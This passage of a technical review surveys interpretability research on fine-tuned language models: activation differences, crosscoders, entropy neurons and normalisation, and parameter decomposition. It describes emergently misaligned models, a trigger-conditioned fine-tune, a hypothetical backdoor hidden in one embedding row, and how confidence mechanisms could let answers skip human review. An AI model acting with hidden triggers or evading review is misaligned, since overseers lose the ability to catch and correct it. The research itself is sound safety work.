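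In some fine-tunes, the change is close to constant across inputs. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks, such as always choosing the riskier of two options. They trained a single layer with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. They recorded the vector that the correction added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the correction acted along almost the same line even on unrelated text. Training a single steering vector instead of the LoRA correction worked as well or better on most of the tasks.

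A constant change can still produce behaviour that depends on the input. In another task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained one vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model then made the distinction almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger when there is one.

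Other fine-tunes change activations in more varied ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. They took the activation changes on unrelated prompts, subtracted the mean change on training prompts, projected the result onto the principal components of the training changes, and added the mean back. With 128 components, the rebuilt changes had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real ones at the last token of the prompt. The match was worse with fewer components, so the mean alone did not describe the whole change.

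### Reading the average difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how much the average difference reveals. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake. Six had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Such narrow training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which the model also behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects.

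The researchers ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 general texts unrelated to the training. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j)

in the middle layer. To read this vector, they used a technique called Patchscope. They inserted a scaled copy at the end of a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning, according to an AI grader. The cat-loving model's list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

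They also steered each fine-tuned model by adding the scaled vector at every token while it answered ordinary requests. The steered text closely resembled the fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

AI agents based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Some agents received the Patchscope tokens and the steered answers, while others could only question the models. A grader scored their conclusions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 required little more than identifying the general subject, while a 4 or 5 required specific details.

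| Information from the average differences | Questions allowed | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace also persisted in a harder test on five sets of false facts in two models. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, so the difference included everything chat training had changed. The agents did about equally well.

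To find out what the trace does, Minder, Slocum and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ̄ with the original model's. Unlike zero ablation, this undoes only what training changed along that direction. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their own training documents in all three cases tested. On unrelated text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, while the Gemma model became slightly worse, about as much as it did with control directions. The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document has the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. The experiment is good evidence that the trace affects predictions, but it covered only false-fact models and does not show that the trace causes emergent misalignment.

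Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace dropped to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect on learning was smaller in the other two models.

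Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that narrow fine-tunes may be unrealistic test cases for methods meant to study commercial models. A method could identify a hidden objective in a narrow fine-tune just by detecting the constant vector, and fail on a model trained on varied data. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training data as possible without losing the trained objective. Subtracting the average difference would be a useful check, because a method that still works without it must be detecting something else.

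### Shared and model-specific features

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that researchers can see which features the models share. In the version that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the two reconstructions are

original: Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ + b

fine-tuned: Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ′ + b′.

Feature j has one strength fⱼ, calculated from both models' activations, but a separate direction in each model, dⱼ in the original and dⱼ′ in the fine-tuned one. The feature counts as specific to the fine-tuned model if dⱼ is close to zero and dⱼ′ is not, and as shared if the two have similar lengths.

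Each model also has its own constant, b or b′. As in an ordinary SAE, these constants can absorb whatever is the same at every token. If fine-tuning only added δ to every activation, the crosscoder could set b′ = b + δ and leave the features unchanged, so researchers should also examine b′ − b.

Fine-tuning can also change shared features. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand features specific to it. Most shared features had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand, the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, though they did not investigate. Inspecting only the model-specific features would miss these shared ones, which may be nearly as numerous.

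Fine-tuning can also make a model apply an old concept to new inputs. For example, suppose the original model represents villainy only when reading crime fiction, and the fine-tuned model also does so when answering questions about money. A shared feature can't be active in one model and inactive in the other on the same question, so the crosscoder may need a separate, model-specific feature for the new use. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that crosscoders can't distinguish a new use of an old concept from a new concept.

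A single dictionary applied to both models can detect when fine-tuning makes a model use an existing concept more. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained an SAE on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and measured how much each feature's average strength rose after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, called "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is strong evidence that the direction can control the behaviour, although the researchers chose their final ten features partly for how well they steered. If they had first subtracted each model's own average feature strengths, every feature's average rise would have been zero.

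The number of features that count as specific also depends on how researchers train the crosscoder. In the original method, a penalty on the length of each direction can push dⱼ to zero even if the original model has the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model were not. Keeping only the most active features, instead of penalising length, largely solved this problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that crosscoders also miss small changes from narrow fine-tuning, because shared features tend to take up the limited number of active slots. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this bias toward shared features by reserving some features for each model.

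Specific features account for much of the difference between models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues added the chat model's features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of a reply, the more specific half of 3,176 features removed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6 per cent for the less specific half. Replacing everything the crosscoder represented, including the shared features and the constants, removed 78 per cent. Some of the remaining difference therefore probably lies outside the specific features.

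### A direction common to misaligned models

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) calculated a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models by subtracting one average activation from another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these directions had cosines above 0.8 with each other, and that adding or removing them could raise or lower misalignment. A direction from one model also suppressed misalignment in others, which is causal evidence for a shared mechanism in the models tested.

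Subtracting what several misaligned models have in common would remove most of such a direction. For three vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.8, the mean accounts for about 87 per cent of the squared length. A different subtraction can isolate the direction. In the example below, the first number represents misalignment, and the other two represent medicine and finance.

| Fine-tuned on | Change in activations | Minus the mean of both rows | Minus the change from good advice on the same subject |
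|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | (5, 2, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Bad financial advice | (5, 0, 2) | (0, −1, 1) | (5, 0, 0) |

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows the reasoning in the last column. Its comparison cancels out changes that come only from the subject of the training data, and it prioritizes features that recur across subjects.

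However, the common direction does not extend to every kind of harmful training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. The drop is evidence that the model's own direction helps cause the misaligned answers. The increase is harder to explain because the two directions are almost unrelated, but it counts against using one direction as a general remedy.

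*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training. Giordani calculated how instruction training had changed a Qwen model's final-layer activations on insecure code and on toxic conversations. The main direction of change for toxic conversations closely matched the second main direction for insecure code. This evidence is only correlational, because Giordani did not test the effect of adding or removing the direction. Instruction training may also shift activations in a similar way on harmless text, so the match may be unrelated to safety.

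Giordani also reports that insecure code produces opposing training gradients depending on whether the user asks for it for educational purposes. But Giordani computed the cosines between gradients after subtracting their mean. If that mean covers both sets of examples, the two sets would look opposed even if the original gradients were nearly parallel, because centred vectors point away from each other on average. The analysis shows that the gradients differ, but not that they push the model in opposite directions.

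In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B. They ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

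| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is direct evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment, and the random replacements make general damage an unlikely explanation. But the test used only nine prompts. All three fine-tunes also used bad advice as training data, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for that kind of data.

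Researchers can also intervene before misalignment develops. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes projecting a small set of directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. This prevented broad misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions, while projecting out the same number of random directions left a misalignment rate of 27.5 per cent. The removed directions overlapped with the model's assistant direction, but correcting for this overlap didn't change the result. The experiment is strong evidence that these directions help cause misalignment during training, though it doesn't show that an already misaligned model depends on them.

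*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports similar evidence from weights. When weights identified from one harmful subject were deleted before fine-tuning, training on another harmful subject often caused less misalignment. An analysis that kept only the weights specific to each subject would have missed these weights.

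## Normalisation layers held fixed

Researchers often treat the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant when they trace how one part of a model affects another. When the model runs, the divisor depends on the whole residual stream vector, so a component can change the output just by making that vector longer. An analysis that holds the divisor constant can't detect this effect.

### What the neighbouring weights can absorb

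Layer normalisation turns a vector x into

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m)/√(v + ε) + β.

Here m is the average of the vector's entries, v is their variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. RMSNorm has no subtraction and no bias. For a vector with d entries and length ‖x‖, it is

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x√d/‖x‖.

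The weights on either side of the layer can absorb most of this exactly. Suppose the next step multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b, and write x̂ for the vector after the subtraction and division. Then

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ))x̂ + (Wβ + b).

So one can add Wβ to b, multiply each column of W by the matching entry of γ, and drop the gain and bias from the layer without changing any output. The subtraction of m is also linear, so one can fold it into the matrices before the layer, as in the speed-up by Guo and colleagues.

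No fixed matrix can do the division in RMSNorm, however, because doubling x doubles the result of any matrix multiplication but leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the model has to recompute this step for every input.

### Why analysts freeze the divisor

The final state of the residual stream is a sum of component outputs c₁, …, cₙ. If w is the unembedding row for some token and s is the divisor, that token's logit is, apart from a constant,

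w·c₁/s + … + w·cₙ/s.

*Direct logit attribution* records the divisor s during a normal run and treats each term as one component's contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used this method on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family to measure how much each layer raised the logit of the most likely token. It fixed s at its recorded value because this makes every layer's effect linear and matches the calculation the model performs.

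This is a correct breakdown of one logit, but it does not predict what would happen without c₁, because removing c₁ changes s, which divides all the other terms.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to whole networks, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparse features to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks, then drew *attribution graphs*, which show how much each active feature adds to later features and to the logits for a single prompt. To make the contributions add up, they froze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. After they added back the features' reconstruction errors, this substitute model gave exactly the same output as the original.

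The substitute and original models respond differently when someone changes an activation. One layer after such a change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew over later layers. The sizes of the effects were much less accurate than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation divisors cause this. Their explanation is plausible because normalisation in the original model shortens a lengthened vector to a standard length before each block.

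The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that this happens because later layers write new information at a larger scale instead of deleting old information. The normalisation divisor then grows, which makes the old information fade. If they are right, an attribution graph would show that the old information contributes little, but not that the later layers caused this, because the graph treats the divisor as fixed.

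Freezing can also help to isolate a mechanism. McGrath and colleagues found that after they ablated one attention layer, a later one often compensated for part of the loss. But an ablation also changes the length of the stream, which rescales everything downstream and could look like compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) checked this in GPT-2 Small by ablating the heads that copy the correct name to the output, with every LayerNorm divisor frozen. The known backup heads kept 81 per cent of their growth, so rescaling did not cause most of it. The score for telling backup heads from other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect.

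### A neuron that only changes the length

Suppose the final state has length 5, and after normalisation the top token's logit is 4 higher than that of the only likely alternative. Counting only these two tokens, the top token has probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. Now suppose a neuron in the last layer adds a vector of length 12 that is perpendicular to the state and that the unembedding maps to zero.

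The new length is √(25 + 144) = 13. The part of the state that affects the logits is unchanged, but the model now divides it by 13 instead of 5, so the gap shrinks to 4 × 5/13 = 1.54.

| Length of the added vector | Total length | Logit gap | Probability of the top token | Neuron's effect on the gap, divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.00 | 0.98 | none |
| 12 | 13 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0 |
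| 24 | 24.5 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0 |

With the divisor frozen, the neuron's measured effect is zero however strongly it fires. The neuron changes the model's confidence but leaves the top token the same in every row, so checking whether its removal changes the model's answer would also miss the effect. The second row is equivalent to sampling from the model at a temperature of 2.6 instead of 1.

### Entropy neurons

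*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes such a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium replica. It had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model, yet it changed the differences between logits less than any other neuron. Training penalised large weights, so a useless neuron's weights should have shrunk.

They forced the neuron's activation higher and found that the LayerNorm divisor rose sharply. The predictions' entropy also rose, so they became more spread out, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. Another neuron, whose output pointed in nearly the opposite direction, lowered the entropy. They called neurons of the first kind *entropy neurons*, but warned that forcing an activation doesn't show how the model normally uses the neuron. In some cases, raising the activation lowered the entropy.

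Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, then worked out the mechanism. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. It could use all 768 directions, but it shrinks about a dozen of them almost to nothing. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions, so they can lengthen the vector with very little direct effect on any logit.

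To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the divisor, they replaced its activation with its mean and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss in two ways:

- The *total effect* lets the final normalisation recalculate its divisor.
- The *direct effect* keeps the divisor from the normal run.

The share of a neuron's effect that passes through normalisation is 1 − direct/total. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly, so freezing the divisor is harmless for most neurons in that layer. For the six entropy neurons, the difference was large, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. Normalisation accounted for about 80 per cent of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

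Like any mean ablation, both measures miss constant contributions. If a neuron lengthened every final state by adding the same vector to each, it would lower the model's confidence everywhere but still score zero on both measures.

To find out what the neurons are for, Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens repeated once, so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. During the second copy, they kept the activation of individual entropy neurons from rising above its average in the first copy. For one neuron, this cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 per cent. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the same neuron less active, so the model evidently lowers its confidence when it is copying.

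On ordinary web text, this neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident mistakes. In one example, GPT-2 wrongly predicted with high confidence that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss.

Some confidence regulation doesn't depend on normalisation. In Pythia 410M, the same study found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. Attribution with a frozen divisor can detect these neurons because they act on the logits directly.

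Sparse autoencoders also pick up the nearly unused directions. In an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that features aligned with these directions made up 40 per cent of the dense features. The text on which these features fire reveals little about their purpose, and they mostly promote tokens the model rarely saw in training. They include the entropy-regulating features mentioned earlier, and removing the strongest of these had a substantially smaller effect when the RMSNorm divisor was frozen. Other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy, so a feature's alignment with these directions isn't enough to identify it as a confidence mechanism.

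### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If the division makes models hard to analyse, researchers could remove it from the model as well as from the analysis. Baroni and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each divisor with a constant, its average over many tokens, and continued training so that the model could adapt. Removing every normalisation layer at once ruined the model, so they removed them one at a time over 300 to 800 training steps. They also added a penalty for differences in spread between the final states at different tokens.

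The table gives the average prediction loss on a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of texts.

| Model | Original | Trained further, LayerNorm kept | Trained further, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by only 0.01 to 0.06 compared with further training alone. Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling".

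The average loss on filtered text understates the risk of removing LayerNorm. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original. The two models performed similarly on all but a tiny fraction of the text, and the researchers attribute the difference to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. The filter had removed sequences containing tokens, such as control characters, that were absent from the extra training data. Normalisation limits how large the logits can get because it gives every final state the same length before the gain is applied. Dividing by a constant doesn't limit them, which probably explains how a few unusual inputs could raise the average loss so much.

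Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, the researchers compared direct logit attribution with the actual change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and recalculated the divisor. (They call this change the direct effect, although Stolfo and colleagues use that term for the change with the divisor fixed.) The average error was 49 per cent of the average effect in the original model, 58 per cent after further training with LayerNorm, and zero without LayerNorm.

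The zero follows from the algebra, since dividing by a constant is linear. It applies only to a head's direct contribution to the logits, and the head's influence through later blocks is still nonlinear. The 49 per cent is more informative because it shows how inaccurate the usual approximation is for ordinary attention heads as well as for a few unusual neurons.

*Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. Researchers had suspected that normalisation caused many of its errors, but on 480 prompts it was about as accurate with LayerNorm as without it. Other nonlinear steps, such as attention, must cause most of the errors in that test.

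Removing LayerNorm disabled the entropy neurons. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest with its mean changed the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but not in the model without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives the first figure as 0.0019, apparently a misprint, since its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large for the loss of these neurons alone to explain.

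A model without LayerNorm is therefore easier to analyse partly because it lacks a mechanism the original has. Among other differences, the first token's vector no longer grows to several times the length of the others. Baroni and colleagues suggest using such models, with caution, as stand-ins for the originals, but these models are poor stand-ins when the question is about confidence.

### Copying from the context

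Entropy neurons may also affect which answer a model gives. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by its beginning, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". A model can copy "Japanese" from the context or answer "English" from memory. They replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average. In Phi-1.5 they did this to 12 neurons, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 in the last layer.

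Some answers switched to the context, including the one about Kentucky. Among Phi-1.5's answers that had matched neither source, 2.5 per cent switched, compared with 0.3 per cent when the researchers ablated random neurons instead. Among answers from memory, 0.4 per cent switched, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons. The reported shifts towards the context were 6.2 per cent in Llama-3-8B, 3.3 per cent in GPT-2 and 2 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more than ablating about 99 per cent of random sets did, but the results were weaker for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

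This is reasonable evidence that the neurons reduce copying a little, but not that they usually determine whether the model answers from context or memory. Rescaling can't explain the whole effect either. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm without a bias, so a change in the final divisor multiplies all its logits by the same positive number and leaves the top token unchanged. The researchers always took the top token, so the switches in that model must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, presumably where two answers were nearly tied. An analysis with a frozen divisor would have found the same switches. In models with LayerNorm, the learned bias adds a constant to each logit that the divisor does not rescale, so a change in the divisor could change the top token when two are nearly tied.

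### Confidence and monitoring

The consequences for monitoring are inferences from the mechanism, because none of these studies tested a monitoring system. The evidence on entropy neurons also comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Suppose a company sends an answer to a human reviewer when the model gives it a probability below 0.9. In the example with lengths 5 and 13, the reviewer sees the answer if the neuron is active (0.82) but not if it is silent (0.98), although the answer is the same. If later fine-tuning weakened the neuron, fewer answers would go to review without the model becoming more accurate. An attribution graph would not show the cause, because the neuron's contribution to the logits is zero in both cases. Training that rewarded a model for avoiding review could in principle produce the same change, although none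 of these studies found a model that had learned to avoid review this way.

Confidence could also be misleadingly low. Many systems answer questions from retrieved documents and treat high entropy as a sign that the model is making something up. If copying activates entropy neurons, an answer taken correctly from a document could look uncertain. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which studies uncertainty estimates for such systems, notes that earlier tests covered only exact repetitions and short repeated phrases, so they did not show whether the mechanism also operates when a model has to reconcile a document with what it already knows.

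Asking the model how sure it is may not solve the problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes one possible account, in which a model's stated confidence is a readout of its token probabilities. But the output of the last MLP block goes only to the final normalisation and the unembedding, so later tokens cannot attend to it. A model that comments on its previous answer therefore has no direct access to how the entropy neurons in that block changed the probabilities. It could use only the token it chose and earlier signals, including those that drive the neurons.

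For a neuron in the last layer, measuring the missing effect takes little compute. A researcher can ablate the neuron once with the divisor frozen and once with it recalculated, repeating only the last normalisation and the unembedding. The comparison should include the probabilities as well as the top token, since the top token may be the same in both runs.

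## Embeddings and other weights left out of parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition explains a model through its weights instead of its activations, so any weights it omits leave a gap in the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model but left out its embedding table, which holds 58 per cent of all the weights.

### Splitting a matrix into parts

A *rank-one* matrix is the product uvᵀ of two vectors. It turns an activation x into (v·x)u, so it measures how much of x lies along v and writes that amount along u. Parameter decomposition rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum of such parts:

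W = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ.

The remainder Δ is the matrix W minus the sum of the C parts. There can be more parts than W has rows or columns, so infinitely many sums would give the same W. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which as few parts as possible are needed for each token.

They train a second network to predict an importance g, between 0 and 1, for every part at every token. (Going by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.) They then run the model with each part multiplied by

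m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training penalises high importances and also penalises changes in the model's predictions, so a part should get a low importance only if the model can do without it.

In some runs r is random, and in others an optimiser searches for the values that do the most damage. The search exposes parts that cancel each other. If one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5. The method therefore has to count both as important.

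The 24 attention and MLP matrices were given 38,912 parts, and about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. An average token needs 205 of them. But the line between needed and unneeded parts is not sharp. The predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging part strengths, and by 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a strong enough optimiser can add up tiny effects from many parts that the model isn't really using.

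### Where the 58 per cent comes from

| Weights | Calculation | Number | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table, also used as the unembedding | 50,277 × 768 | 38.6 million | 57.7% |
| 16 attention matrices | 16 × 768 × 768 | 9.4 million | 14.1% |
| 8 MLP matrices | 8 × 768 × 3,072 | 18.9 million | 28.2% |

The normalisation layers have at most 6,912 learned scales, about 0.01 per cent of the model, so the table ignores them.

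In a post announcing the work, Bushnaq and colleagues say they decomposed only the 28 million non-embedding parameters. A plain-language summary by Goodfire, the company where four of the eight authors work, mentions "all 24 matrices in the network", which could lead readers to think nothing was left out.

The share is unusually high because the model is small but has a large vocabulary. Token and position embeddings make up about 32 per cent of the weights in GPT-2 Small. In Qwen3-8B, the separate embedding and unembedding matrices make up about 15 per cent.

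More recent studies leave out the same groups of weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "full-model replacement" of 48 matrices in GPT-2 Small that leaves the embeddings, normalisation layers and unembedding unchanged. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a "model-wide" decomposition of 72 matrices in the same model. The counts differ only because GPT-2 stores its query, key and value matrices as one matrix, which the second study counts as three. Both studies cover the same 85 million weights, about 68 per cent of the model.

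Decomposing larger models has proved difficult for other reasons. Cao and colleagues applied their own method and that of Bushnaq and colleagues to single matrices from larger models. An AI judge saw four texts on which a part was active and one from a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. With Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the judge succeeded 20 per cent of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent in Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With Cao and colleagues' method, it succeeded 62 and 57 per cent of the time. The comparison may understate what the older method could do with more tuning, since the developers of the newer one ran it and tested one matrix at a time, but there is no good evidence yet that the older method scales.

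### Why the reconstruction score misses the omission

To score a decomposition, researchers compare the original model with a version that uses the rebuilt matrices. If E is the embedding table, W the original matrices and W′ the rebuilt ones, they compare

f(x | E, W) with f(x | E, W′).

The original and decomposed models use the same embedding table E, so E can't contribute any error. Leaving out more matrices can only make a good score easier to get, and a decomposition that covered none would score perfectly. Scores are therefore comparable only between decompositions that cover the same weights.

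Suppose someone changes the embedding table's row for one rare word so that the model gives dangerous advice whenever a prompt contains it. The 24 matrices stay the same, so the existing parts still add up to them. The score hardly changes on text without the word, and a good score on text with it would only mean that the rebuilt model gives the same dangerous advice as the original.

The score measures how well the parts reproduce what the 24 matrices do with their inputs, so this limit is not a fault in the score. The limit becomes a problem if readers take a high score to mean that the decomposition covers everything the model has learned.

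### The remainder

The tests include the remainder Δ, unlike the embedding. Bushnaq and colleagues fix its importance at zero, so during training the model has to work with Δ at any strength, including none. They also penalise its size, because Δ can be much more complicated than a rank-one part and could otherwise hide useful computation.

The table below shows the model's prediction loss without Δ. The last column gives the percentage of total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

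| What runs in place of the 24 matrices | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original matrices | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each part at a random strength that its importance allows | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Leaving out Δ raises the loss by 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1 per cent. This effect is smaller than the figure of 82.4 per cent suggests, because the loss falls very slowly late in training. Also removing the parts judged unneeded brings the total increase in loss to 0.23, which lowers the typical probability by about a fifth.

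A small average increase in loss can hide a large effect on rare inputs. The average would also rise by 0.01 if leaving out Δ raised the loss by 10 on one token in every 1,000 and had no effect on the rest. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but anyone using the parts to explain a rare behaviour should run the model on that behaviour with and without Δ.

The size of a remainder is also a poor guide to its importance. Yan and colleagues approximated a GPT-2 matrix as the product of two sparse (mostly zero) matrices. They fitted one version to the weights alone and another to the matrix's outputs on real text. At 75 per cent sparsity, the relative error in the weights was 0.366 for the first version and 0.415 for the second. Yet when the two matrices had to be very sparse, the second version harmed the model's predictions less, because its errors were mostly in directions that real activations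 rarely use.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices at once, the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. They then trained the nonzero weights they had kept to predict text, which lowered the loss to 3.44. This repairs the damage from discarding the remainder, but the retrained weights may predict text in a different way from the original model. Cao and colleagues train their parts to reproduce the original matrix's outputs without requiring the parts to add up to that matrix, so their method has no explicit remainder to inspect.

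### Is the embedding already readable?

The best argument for leaving out the embedding is that it is only a lookup table. Each token selects one row, and each row is a rank-one part that the model needs only when that token occurs. On this view, the table is already divided into 50,277 parts and the model uses exactly one at each position, which is sparser than any trained decomposition.

Researchers can also use individual rows without decomposing them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in layer 2 that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced the part's output direction with the unembedding direction for the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked because the meaning of the row for "o" was obvious. However, they chose this example because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the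 same change with fewer side effects.

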